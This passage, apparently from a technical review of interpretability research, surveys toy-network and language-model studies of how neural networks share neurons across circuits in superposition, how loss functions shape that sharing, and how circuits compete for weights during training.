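They estimated feature directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", by averaging the differences between the activations. They then turned a model's activations at an early layer towards one of these directions, without changing their length, and measured the effect near the end of the model. For each pair of directions, they recorded how far they had to turn the activations before the effect passed a threshold, first for each direction alone and then for mixtures. They summarized the results with an exponent q in the equation

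(x/x₀)^q + (y/y₀)^q = 1

x and y are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just reaches the threshold, and x₀ and y₀ are the amounts needed when each direction is used alone. If q is 2, a mixture is as effective as a single direction, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each, while a larger q means the mixture needs a bigger push. A q of 2 would be a problem for error correction in superposition, because the model's response then couldn't favor more directions than the model has dimensions.

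In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent was 2.30 across 318 pairs of directions from matched prompts. It was 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, and between 1.97 and 2.02 for three kinds of control directions. The exponents for directions from matched prompts were also above 2 in five other models. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, the exponent fell to about 2.

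The effect is small. With an exponent of q = 2.3, an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a single direction does. But errors in the estimated directions may hide part of the effect. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3–3.4, and it fell to 2.3–2.6 when the tested directions were moderately wrong.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge other explanations. The models may have learned a general robustness to small changes, or they may push unusual activations back towards their normal range. Preliminary searches for directions with a high exponent also found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The study measured how models respond to artificial changes, not how much interference their own circuits produce, so we can't tell from it how much any correction reduces the harm from keeping a circuit.

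## Which shared circuits gradient descent finds

Theorists can often design weights that let many circuits share neurons, but this matters for trained networks only if gradient descent finds similar weights. Researchers have mostly tested whether it does on networks with one layer of neurons and more functions to compute than neurons. Some of these networks learned shared circuits. Others used one neuron for each of half the functions and didn't compute the rest. In one task, changing the loss function was enough to switch between the two outcomes.

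### Absolute values with too few neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes networks trained to output the absolute value of each input feature. The features were usually 0 and otherwise between −1 and 1. Computing one absolute value takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned to use one such pair of neurons for each feature.

Elhage and colleagues then used 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 separate circuits. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before. When features were common, each neuron served a single feature. When they were rare enough, neurons served several features each, and the network represented more features than it had neurons. At intermediate frequencies, the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons, while a few other neurons each served many features.

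In one network, the researchers traced how two features shared a neuron without ruining each other's outputs. The neuron responds to positive values of feature 1 and negative values of feature 2, with unequal weights such as

a = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

It adds ½a to the output for feature 1 and 2a to the output for feature 2. If only feature 2 is active, with value −1, then a is ½. Output 2 correctly receives 1, and output 1 has an error of only ¼. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then a is 2. Output 1 correctly receives 1, but output 2 has an error of 4.

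With equal weights, each feature would cause an error of 1 in the other's output. The unequal weights make most of the interference run from feature 1 to output 2, where another neuron can cancel it. That second neuron fires when feature 1 is positive and has a strong negative connection to output 2. It pushes the output to zero or below, and the final ReLU sets any negative value to 0, the correct answer.

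The cancellation can fail when both features are active. Suppose the inhibiting neuron subtracts 4x₁, and the features have values x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.8. The shared neuron adds 1.2 to output 2, the inhibiting neuron subtracts 2, and the neuron for positive values of feature 2 adds 0.8. The output is 0 instead of 0.8, so feature 2's circuit fails on this input.

Elhage and colleagues couldn't use the loss to measure how much extra computation came from sharing, because they produced sharing by making features rarer, which also changes the task. Measuring the benefit requires a fixed task and a known score for a network that doesn't share.

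### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built such a task to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Their network received 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1 and had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each feature xᵢ. A fixed random embedding wrote the features into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. A layer of 50 neurons read from this stream and added its output back.

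The stream already carries xᵢ, so the neurons apparently need to add only ReLU(xᵢ), which one neuron can compute for one feature. Braun and colleagues therefore compared the trained network with one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083.

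The trained network had a lower loss than this, and several neurons took part in each function. It appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should if this were computation in superposition, so they cautiously called it "compressed computation" instead.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random embedding. Its 100 directions are not quite perpendicular, so the stream returns each feature with traces of the others. If the stream returns x − Mx, where the matrix M holds these traces, the neurons have to output

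ReLU(x) + Mx

to reach the target. The task therefore contains a linear mixing term that nobody had intended.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on this target with different versions of M. With M set to zero and sparse inputs, the network did no better than one that computes only half the functions. To test whether the mixing only helped training find a good solution, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. The loss immediately returned to that of a network that computes half the functions.

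With random mixing, the loss fell as the typical entry of M grew to about 0.03 and rose again beyond that. Overlaps between the random directions in the original embedding are about this size, since 1/√1000 is 0.032. Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single training runs without error bars. Still, the experiments all support the same conclusion, and the result without mixing has a simple mathematical explanation.

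### Why sharing gained nothing

In the task without mixing, the network's responses to the 100 inputs with a single feature active at value 1 form a 100-by-100 table. The correct table has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. But every response is a weighted sum of 50 neurons' outputs, so at most 50 rows of the network's table can be linearly independent. By the n − m limit for linear readouts, the squared errors add up to at least 100 − 50 = 50.

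Serving 50 features perfectly and dropping the other 50 gives a total of 50, so sharing can at best match that total on these inputs. Sharing probably does worse on inputs with several active features, because a negative value of one feature can switch off a neuron that another feature depends on.

Mixing changes the correct table to the identity matrix plus M. This strengthens some directions of the table and weakens others, so a network that reproduces the 50 strongest directions leaves out less than it would without mixing. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' weights lay mostly along the top 50 directions. This probably explains part of the advantage, though they could not fully account for the trained network's loss.

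The argument depends on the outputs being plain weighted sums. The absolute-value network and the storage model both end with a ReLU, which removes negative interference. This is probably one reason those networks learned shared circuits under squared error and this one didn't.

### Raising the power of the error

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and with it the mixing term. Their network has 50 neurons without biases and must output ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs. When trained on squared error, the network still handled 50 features and dropped the other 50. When trained on the average fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 functions about equally well.

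The standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their average measures how unevenly the network treats its features. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half all have the same nonzero error. It was 0.999 under squared error. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 in place of 2, it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it varied by at most 0.003 across ten random seeds.

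A higher exponent helps because it penalizes many small errors less relative to one large error. With squared error, 100 errors of 0.1 add the same loss as one error of 1. With fourth powers, it takes 10,000.

This changes the best arrangement, as the table argument shows. If the network shares its neurons and outputs every active feature at a fraction g of its true value, the limit of 50 independent rows means that the squared leaks onto the other 99 outputs add up to at least g². The squared error for an active feature is therefore at least (1 − g)² + g². This bound is lowest at g = ½, where it equals ½, the same as the average error for a network that handles only half the features.

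With fourth powers, the signal error becomes (1 − g)⁴. If the leaks spread evenly over the 99 outputs, each is about a tenth of g, and their fourth powers add up to only g⁴/99. The table gives the lowest error that sharing could reach on inputs with one active feature of value 1.

| Exponent | Best output strength g | Lowest error with sharing | Average error when half are served |
|---|---|---|---|
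| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.058 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.0056 | 0.50 |

So sharing is worse than serving half the features when the error exponent is below 2, which is squared error, and better when it is above 2. For an exponent of 4, the calculation predicts that outputs shrink to 82% of their true values, and the trained network shrank them to about 81%. Like the pentagon's scaled-down readout, this shrinkage loses some signal but makes the leaks smaller. The trained network's loss was 28 times lower than the loss from serving half the features, compared with 89 times lower in the table. The difference is unsurprising, since the trained network also has to handle inputs with several active features and can't spread its leaks perfectly evenly.

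The cost-benefit hypothesis therefore predicts different outcomes for the same circuits depending on the loss. Under squared error, an extra circuit reduces the loss by at most as much as its interference increases it. Under fourth-power error, the many small errors that each extra circuit adds barely increase the loss, so all 100 circuits are worth keeping, although none is as accurate as a circuit with its own neuron.

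### The same split in 400 networks

Borobia and colleagues found a similar effect in 400 small networks with two or four times as many features as neurons. They asked how many features could be active at once before at least one became unreadable. A feature is unreadable if no weighted sum with a threshold can always distinguish when it is active from when it is not. The table gives typical results for networks with twice as many features as neurons.

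| Neurons | Squared error | Fourth power | Untrained random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 200 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 400 | 1 | 10 | 8 |

Squared error gave some features such short directions that interference from the other features could be mistaken for them, while fourth-power error kept every feature readable. These numbers describe the worst feature on the worst input, so we can infer little from them about typical accuracy. The advantage over random weights shrank with size, from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400 before rounding. Borobia and colleagues used the same number of training steps at every width, so the largest networks may have needed more training.

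Another of their experiments shows that training lowers cross-talk only as far as doing so reduces the loss, which makes cross-talk alone a poor measure of a circuit's loss. They fixed random feature directions and trained only the readout. The trained readout had nearly twice the least possible cross-talk, but its training loss was less than a quarter of that of the readout with the least cross-talk. When they trained the directions too, the cross-talk came within about 3% of the minimum and the loss was lower as well.

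### The code behind the hundred functions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how their network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. The weights from the features to the neurons fall into two groups, around 0.34 and around −0.02. The large weights give each feature a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that fire when the feature is positive. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features.

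A feature with value 1 raises the neurons in its codeword to about 0.34 and makes the others slightly negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. Two random codewords of this size share 0.6 neurons on average. A typical pair of features therefore shares one neuron or none, and a single feature's signal reaches most other outputs only weakly.

The learned output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that best undoes them. Replacing the learned output weights with a scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%. Because the codewords overlap so little, each output depends mostly on the neurons in its own feature's codeword.

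The researchers used a swap test to check that the codewords identify the features. They placed the activations that one feature produces on the neurons of a second feature's codeword and recorded which output was largest. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature's output was largest.

They then rebuilt the network from its codewords and three fitted numbers: one value for the large input weights, one for the small ones, and an output scale. They also tried codewords they designed themselves.

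| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Learned codewords, three fitted numbers | 1.13 |
| Best designed codewords, three fitted numbers | 1.12 |
| Designed codewords without reducing overlaps | 1.7–1.9 |
| Half the features served, constant offset for the rest | 26 |
| Half the features served, the rest dropped | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

Which neurons a feature gets hardly matters, as long as no two codewords overlap much. The remaining 12–13% comes from details of the weights that the researchers only partly understand. For example, neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation among the large weights.

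Hänni and colleagues' theoretical construction for ANDs also uses random sparse codes. The trained network resembles it only loosely, because the network handles graded values in a single layer and has none of the construction's accuracy guarantees. But the network shows that gradient descent can find this kind of code from random weights when doing so lowers the loss.

### Dense circuits for pairs

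Training can also find a circuit quite unlike the theorists' designs. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to output the AND of every pair of 100 on/off inputs, with three inputs active at a time. The main network had 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs.

Each neuron in the sparse construction reads only a small fraction of the inputs, but in the trained network every neuron read every input and contributed to every output. Each neuron's input weights were about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no apparent pattern in which inputs got which weight.

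For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups. Group A has the positive weight for both inputs, group C has the negative weight for both, and groups B1 and B2 have one of each. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the groups respond as follows.

| Inputs | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
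| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly the AND. Other active inputs add noise to every neuron, but the readout averages over hundreds of neurons. Combining the four groups differently gives any other function of two on/off inputs, including XOR.

Newgas estimates that with s active inputs and d neurons, the variance of the error is of order s²/d for the dense circuit and, up to logarithms, s/√d for the sparse construction. By this estimate, the dense circuit is better when few inputs are active. The estimate is approximate and applies to very large networks. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the sparse construction would hardly be sparse, because its formula would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs.

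Weight decay also favors the dense circuit. It penalizes the squares of the weights, so the penalty for reading a result from one neuron with a weight of 1 is 100 times the penalty for reading it from 100 neurons with weights of 0.01. Even with enough neurons for each pair to have its own, the networks spread each AND over all the neurons.

The weighting of the loss is a likely reason these networks shared neurons even though their outputs were plain weighted sums and the loss used squared errors. With three active inputs, 3 pairs have both inputs active, 291 have one, and 4,656 have neither. Newgas weighted the errors so that the three cases contributed equally, which makes an error on a true AND count about 1,500 times as much as an error on a pair with neither input active. Missing an AND therefore increases the loss far more than many faint false readings, just as it would if the loss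 raised errors to a higher power.

Sharing broke down when ten or more of the 100 inputs were active. Some networks added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4, which gives 0.4 when one is active and 0.8 when both are. In others, the input weights stayed near their random starting values and training changed only the readout.

However, random input weights do not hurt performance much. When Newgas froze them at random values, the readout learned a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. So much of the performance came from training the readout, which used ANDs that a random layer already makes readable. The readout had a separate weight for every neuron and output, so the circuits competed for neurons but hardly at all for weights.

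### Codes that mark which inputs are active

In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a network to identify its active inputs. The network receives the sum of several tokens' vectors, each multiplied by a random positive number, and has to assign equal probability to those tokens and zero to all others. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions.

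The network learned a solution that resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items belong to a set. Each item has a fixed random group of bits, and adding the item to the set switches them on. An item passes the membership check if all its bits are on. Items in the set always pass, but other items can also pass if the items in the set happen to have switched on all their bits.

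In the trained network, each token has a group of neurons that it switches on when active. The hidden layer evens out the activations, so a neuron that several tokens share ends up about as active as one that belongs to a single token. The output for each token then depends on how much of its group is on. The groups are exactly the same in the input and output weights.

The network usually gave nearly all the probability to the correct tokens. Occasionally it gave an extra token about the same probability as the correct ones. In the case Gibson examined, every neuron in the extra token's group also belonged to the group of at least one active token. Tokens with one neuron outside those groups received only a little probability. The network therefore makes a large error on rare inputs, whereas a code with many small overlaps makes small errors on almost all inputs.

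Overlap between active tokens helps here because together they cover fewer neurons. For example, suppose there are 60 neurons, each token uses six, and five tokens are active. If their groups don't overlap, they cover 30 neurons, and the chance that another random token has all six of its neurons covered is about 1.2%. If overlaps reduce the total to 24 neurons, that chance falls to about 0.3%.

Gibson's loss measures how far the output probabilities are from the correct ones, as language-model training does. It also penalizes misses more than false positives. With ten correct tokens, one false positive lowers each probability from 1/10 to 1/11, which raises the loss by only 0.095. Ignoring a correct token raises the loss without limit as that token's probability approaches zero. Training with this loss therefore favors keeping some signal for every token.

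Gibson's analysis explains why the network rarely produces false positives, but not why it spreads probability more evenly among the correct tokens than the analysis predicts. Gibson also stresses that there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

### Routing in trained networks

All the networks so far had a separate output for each function. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied networks with a single output, which should be true if at least one of several ANDs is true. In one example, the network had 16 neurons and 16 inputs grouped into eight pairs.

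Training connected the two inputs of each AND to the same neurons. For example, the paired inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights to the same six neurons that had positive connections to the output. Inputs 3 and 4, from different pairs, shared only two such neurons, so together they produced a much weaker signal. Other neurons responded when only one input of a pair was active and reduced the output. Adler and Shavit had used the same routing in their theoretical construction.

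The codes overlapped even though there were two neurons for every AND. One neuron responded to four of the eight pairs. Adler and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that gradient descent is more likely to end up with overlapping codes because there are many more good arrangements with overlapping codes than with separate ones.

They then added more ANDs, each with four inputs chosen from 32, so that there were fewer neurons per AND. They trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons and averaged the results over ten random formulas. At each size, errors began to appear when there were about as many ANDs as neurons.

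Counting the weights explains this limit. About half the neurons raise the output, and about half their input weights are positive. Their other input weights must be negative so that the network can distinguish four inputs of the same AND from four inputs of different ANDs. With j neurons, this leaves about 32j/4 = 8j useful weights. Each AND needs four useful weights per coding neuron, so k ANDs can have about 2j/k coding neurons each, or about two each when there are as many ANDs as neurons.

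The trained networks came close to this maximum, and errors began when the average fell below 1.5 to 2 coding neurons per AND. Below that average, some ANDs had no coding neuron, and the training error rose with the number of such ANDs. The networks didn't switch to another method when this happened.

This is some of the most direct evidence that circuits can crowd each other out. But it shows only the limit of the coding scheme that training found, and better weights may exist. These networks never computed many more ANDs than they had neurons, so they hardly reached computation in superposition. ANDs of two inputs overlap more easily, and Adler and colleagues report that networks could handle many more of them.

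### Memorized pairs and facts

Some trained networks avoid the competition by learning a simpler circuit. In one experiment, researchers trained six neurons to recognize eight famous people from their first and last names. They expected each neuron to respond to several people and each person to activate several neurons. Some neurons did this, but others used a method that needs no superposition.

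The trick gives each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score, so only correct pairs add up to zero. Two neurons, one for positive sums and one for negative sums, can reject every mismatch, however many people there are, as long as no name appears in two pairs. Each person needs a different score, so the weights must be more precise when there are more people. In training, a two-neuron network learned this solution reliably only with suitable starting weights or extra help in escaping poor solutions.

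A small number of neurons is therefore weak evidence of shared circuits. Li and colleagues make the same point about width in general, and ask anyone who claims that a trained layer computes in superposition to state which standard of accuracy the layer meets. The two-neuron solution also discards information. Its neurons encode only whether a pair is valid, not whose name it is, so a later circuit could not identify the person from them alone.

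Training can also outdo the best known designs. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Hazy Research, 2026) constructs fact-storing layers whose capacity comes within a factor of 6 to 10 of that of trained layers. Their weight count grows as F log F for F facts, the same form as the lower bound for ordered lists of ANDs. Gradient descent thus seems to improve on these designs by a constant factor, which is compatible with the counting limits.

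### Beyond one layer

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked whether their result depended on the size of the network or on each feature having its own input. Adding a random embedding into 1,000 dimensions changed almost nothing. With an embedding of only 50 dimensions for 100 features, the unevenness ratio rose from 0.03 to 0.20, which still suggests sharing. In a network with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and 500 embedding dimensions, the ratio was 0.06. They didn't check whether these last two networks used the same kind of code.

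Depth is a bigger gap in the evidence, because errors in a deeper network feed into other circuits. Newgas's dense circuit could be a poor choice there, since small networks trained on noisy inputs used only a few neurons for each circuit. Braun and colleagues trained a version of their network with 25 neurons in each of two layers, but it kept the random embedding and residual connection, so a mixing term could also explain its performance.

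These tasks also reward each function directly, and most of them make the functions equally common and unrelated. When a network had to drop half the functions, nothing in the data favored either half, so the random starting weights and training samples must have determined which ones it kept. In a language model, frequencies differ enormously and many circuits affect the loss only through later ones. The one-layer results show that the loss can determine how many circuits a network keeps, but they are much less informative about which ones it keeps when some are common and others rare.

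## How circuits compete for shared weights during training

When training examples require some circuits far more often than others, those circuits dominate the updates to any weight they share with rarely needed ones.

### One weight, two circuits

A small calculation illustrates what this does to a rare circuit. It doesn't describe any particular network. Suppose a French circuit and a chess circuit share one weight w. The French circuit works best when w is 0, the chess circuit works best when w is 1, and each circuit's loss grows with the square of the distance from its best value. Let F be the frequency of French texts times the importance of getting them right, and let C be the same product for chess. The total loss is

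L = ½F(w − 0)² + ½C(w − 1)²

and gradient descent moves the weight at a rate of

dw/dt = F(0 − w) + C(1 − w)

Each circuit's gradient pushes the shared weight toward the value that works best for that circuit. At a given distance from that value, the push is proportional to the circuit's frequency times its importance. Suppose the best value is 1 for the chess circuit and 0 for the other circuit, and let C and F be their respective products of frequency and importance. The two gradients then cancel at the weighted mean, C/(F + C). With F = 0.99 and C = 0.01, the weight settles at 0.01, which is 1% of what the chess circuit needs, and longer training doesn't increase it.

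The outcome changes if the chess circuit can also use a second weight u that doesn't affect the French circuit. Suppose chess now works best when w + u = 1. Then w = 0 and u = 1 is best for both circuits, and training eventually reaches these values. The French circuit gets halfway to its best value in about 0.7 units of time, but the rarer chess circuit takes about 70, so the second weight preserves the chess circuit only if training lasts long enough.

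In this example the starting value of w makes no difference, because the loss has a single minimum. Starting values can matter a great deal in real networks, which multiply the weights of successive layers together.

### When updates cancel and when they add up

Suppose the shared weight w starts at −1. At first, both circuits benefit from a larger w, so every update lowers the loss on both French and chess. Once w passes 0, any update that lowers the loss on chess raises the loss on French.

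Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, describe a similar change in language models with 14 million to 472 million weights. The loss fell quickly at first and then slowed abruptly. They tracked the loss on individual tokens and measured how much of the change cancelled out, on a scale from 0 if the loss on every token moves in the same direction to 1 if the increases exactly offset the decreases. During the slowdown, this measure rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The share of the change that did not cancel out therefore fell from a half to a twentieth, which made overall progress ten times slower. The changes on individual tokens also shrank, but only by a factor of 1.5.

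The slowdown was milder in larger models. After it began, doubling the number of training steps lowered the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the model with 472 million weights. Averaged over all weights, the gradients of different tokens opposed each other more in larger models. But larger models also had more individual weights on which these gradients agreed, and Mircea and colleagues think this explains why larger models improved faster. Those weights would correspond to u in the example.

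Gradient cancellation alone is weak evidence that circuits are interfering. The average gradient is zero at any minimum, so the gradients of individual examples must cancel there, with or without superposition. Ambiguous text also produces opposing gradients. If "the cat sat on the" sometimes continues with "mat" and sometimes with "sofa", raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other, regardless of the network's capacity.

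Overlap between updates can also speed up learning. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose that language models generalize because many examples share part of their gradient, and they report that this helps explain how circuits emerge. One possible reason is that the shared parts add up across examples while the rest mostly cancel. If each of 10,000 examples pulls a weight by 0.01 in a shared direction and by 0.1 in a direction that is random for each example, the shared pulls total 100 and the random ones only about 10.

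A circuit's frequency in the shared-weight calculation should include every example that pushes the weight in the same direction. A circuit that serves a thousand rare cases could therefore outcompete one that serves a single fairly common case.

### One feature at a time or all together

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how quickly networks learn common and rare features with and without superposition. The task has 1,024 features. The frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−a), and the network must output the feature's value multiplied by i^(−b).

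Without superposition, each feature has a weight sᵢ to itself, which obeys the shared-weight equation with only one circuit pulling:

dsᵢ/dt = λᵢ(i^(−b) − sᵢ)

The force λᵢ is proportional to the feature's frequency, so the network learns the features in order, from common to rare. With a = 1.1, the hundredth feature takes about 158 times as long as the first. Chen and colleagues derived the resulting loss, which falls in proportion to t^(−α) in the middle of training, with

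α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

For a = 1.1 and b = 0 the exponent is 0.09, so doubling the training time lowers the loss by only about 6%.

For the version with superposition, they compressed the features into 128 to 512 dimensions along fixed random directions. The network learned a weight matrix that acts on the compressed values and read the results out along the same directions, with a bias and a ReLU. The exponent was about 1 for every combination of a and b they tried, and common and rare features improved together. In one comparison after 1,000 units of time, the network without superposition had learned about 400 of its features and hardly started on the rest, while the one with superposition had made progress on all 1,024.

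This looks like the opposite of a rare circuit losing a shared weight, but the task makes weights easy to share. When b is 0, the correct output for each feature is its own value, so the same matrix serves every feature, and an update for a common feature also helps the rare ones. When b is above 0, the targets differ in size but not in sign. Circuits that require conflicting changes to the matrix might slow each other down instead.

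The speed-up doesn't last. A narrow network's loss eventually reaches a constant floor, which Chen and colleagues allowed for when fitting the exponent, whereas the full-width network can reduce its loss to zero. Superposition helped the network learn rare features earlier here, but didn't give it enough capacity to represent them fully. The directions were random and fixed. The networks without superposition also had no ReLU or bias, so width was not the only difference. Chen and colleagues found an exponent of 1 only with the ReLU and bias, and they have no derivation of it.

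When a network learns its own feature directions, it can improve in jumps, like the sudden changes of capacity in the storage model. Another storage network had six features in three dimensions. The features formed two groups of three, and features in the same group tended to be active together. The network learned in distinct stages, each visible in the loss and each a simple rearrangement of the directions. It found a linear solution before it used the ReLU. Other runs went through different arrangements, apparently depending on which was nearest when an early stage ended. The smooth loss curves of large models may be the sum of many such jumps, in which case one circuit could gain or lose capacity abruptly while the overall loss hardly changed.

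### Data points that push out features

A network trained on a limited dataset can also use its dimensions to store the training examples themselves. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the storage model on datasets of different sizes. The network had only two dimensions for 10,000 features, each active on one input in a thousand. They rescaled every input to the same length, which makes memorizing easier.

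With small datasets, the feature directions looked randomly scattered, but each training example sat at its own corner of a regular polygon. With large datasets, the network stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. With medium-sized datasets, the arrangement was messy, and the loss on new inputs was higher than with less data.

The network switched to storing features at about 5,000 examples. When Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment for a comment published with the paper, the switch occurred at about 20,000, and nobody identified the reason for the difference. Jermyn also tested two explanations for the timing. The first was that weight decay limits the size of the weights and so stops the network from storing more examples. Stronger decay should then make the switch happen earlier, but it made no difference. The second was that each feature must appear several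 times, in different combinations, before the network can distinguish the features. Consistent with this, networks with two dimensions switched when each feature had appeared about ten times, even when Jermyn varied how rare the features were.

Repeated examples show this competition most clearly. Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network stored that example and four features, instead of the five features it would otherwise have learned. Each additional repeated example displaced another feature, and no features remained when more than five examples were repeated.

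A rough version of the cost-benefit rule predicts when a network should memorize a repeated example rather than learn a feature. If each feature is active with probability p, it appears pD times in a dataset of D examples, and learning it reduces the loss each time. An example with n possible features contains about pn active ones, so memorizing an example that appears R times reduces the loss on Rpn feature values. Memorizing therefore reduces the loss more when R is greater than about D/n, regardless of sparsity. Here D/n is 3, so five repeats are enough. Jermyn's measurements were noisy, but for larger datasets the threshold scaled with D/n as predicted, at about 0.4 × D/n. For small values of D/n, the networks needed more repeats than the rule predicts.

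When storing one more feature means removing exactly one other, features compete for room. Their frequency in the training data determines which ones the network keeps, so an accident of data collection, such as a duplicated document, can make the network lose a feature that would be useful on new text.

Some networks memorized a repeated example but later lost it. With intermediate amounts of data, some briefly learned proper features but lost them by the end of training.

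### Conflicts that leave randomness in the weights

Two features that are equally common and equally important may still end up with different amounts of interference, even though the shared-weight calculation gives neither an advantage. This can happen because of what physicists call frustration, in which no arrangement of a system can satisfy the requirements of all its parts at once.

The standard example is a triangle of three magnets, each of which can point up or down. Each pair that points in opposite directions lowers the energy. But if the first magnet points up and the second points down, the third must match one of them, so at most two of the three pairs can be opposite. Six of the eight possible arrangements achieve this. All six have the same energy, so which one the system settles into is random.

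Superposition creates the same kind of conflict. Interference would be lowest if every pair of features were perpendicular, but there are too many features for that. This conflict appears in a network trained to remove noise from its inputs. The network receives 3,072 features, two or three of them active, with a little random noise added to each value. It has to output the clean values through a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. All the features are interchangeable, and training data is unlimited.

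In a comparison network with more neurons than features, the input and output weights converged to only five values, as we would expect when every feature plays the same role. In the narrow network, the weights formed a few clusters but were scattered within each one. The input weights had magnitudes near 0 or 1.5, and the large ones appeared to connect features to neurons at random. As a result, some pairs of features shared more neurons than others. This uneven sharing caused the scatter by pushing each weight slightly away from the centre of its cluster.

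An approximate theory predicts that almost any random pattern of large and small weights is nearly optimal. If so, replacing the pattern that happens to form early in training would bring little improvement, and a feature can suffer more interference than otherwise equivalent features for as long as that pattern lasts. More data wouldn't remove this randomness, because it doesn't come from the data.

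The work is preliminary. It uses an unusual activation function, chosen to simplify the theory, and a loss that gives extra weight to active features, because plain squared error rewards a network for outputting zero everywhere. The theory predicts a bell-curve scatter within each cluster, but some clusters had more structure.

### Which of 29 circles survive

Competition between solutions to the same problem is easiest to follow in modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 is 11. A network can solve this by placing the numbers around a circle, so that adding a number means rotating by a fixed angle. Consecutive numbers can sit one place apart on the circle, two places apart, and so on up to 29, which gives 29 possible circles, each with its own frequency.

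Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained networks that represent each number as a point in 128 dimensions. The random starting points contained faint traces of all 29 circles, but only three to five circles remained after training, while the others shrank almost to nothing.

The strength of these first traces largely predicted which circles survived. Ding and colleagues took ten sets of starting points and trained 50 networks from each, with different random weights in the later layers and a different random split of the data. The correlation between a circle's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85. When they changed one circle's initial strength by hand, it nearly always survived if they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely did if they made it much weaker. This shows that initial strength affects survival and isn't merely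 correlated with it.

Circles that shrank more slowly in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier using initial strength and this early rate of change predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret because only three to five of the 29 circles survive, so unless the sample was balanced, predicting that every circle dies would be right 83% to 90% of the time. The early rate is also not fully separate from initial strength as an explanation, because strong circles tend to have large gradients.

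*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small head start can determine which frequency a neuron learns, even without interference between frequencies. The paper describes a network with 512 neurons trained to add modulo 23, which allows 11 frequencies. Each neuron starts with a mixture of all 11 and ends with one. While the weights are small, the frequencies within a neuron grow independently. But each frequency has input and output weights, and the growth of each set depends on the size of the other, so a frequency grows faster the larger it already is.

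Suppose two frequencies have well-aligned input and output weights, in the proportion that growth tends to produce, and one starts 10% larger. Under their equations, the larger one is twice the size of the other by the time it has grown tenfold, and 11 times the size by the time it has grown a hundredfold, even though neither has affected the other. The equations hold only while the weights are small. Alignment also matters. He and colleagues proved that among frequencies of equal size, the one whose input and output weights start closest to alignment comes to dominate.

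A frequency that lost within one neuron could still survive in another, and all 11 frequencies survived somewhere among the 512 neurons. Having the full set gave the most accurate answers for a given number of neurons. Ding and colleagues' networks kept far fewer circles, but they had to pass every number through a shared representation and were trained with strong weight decay.

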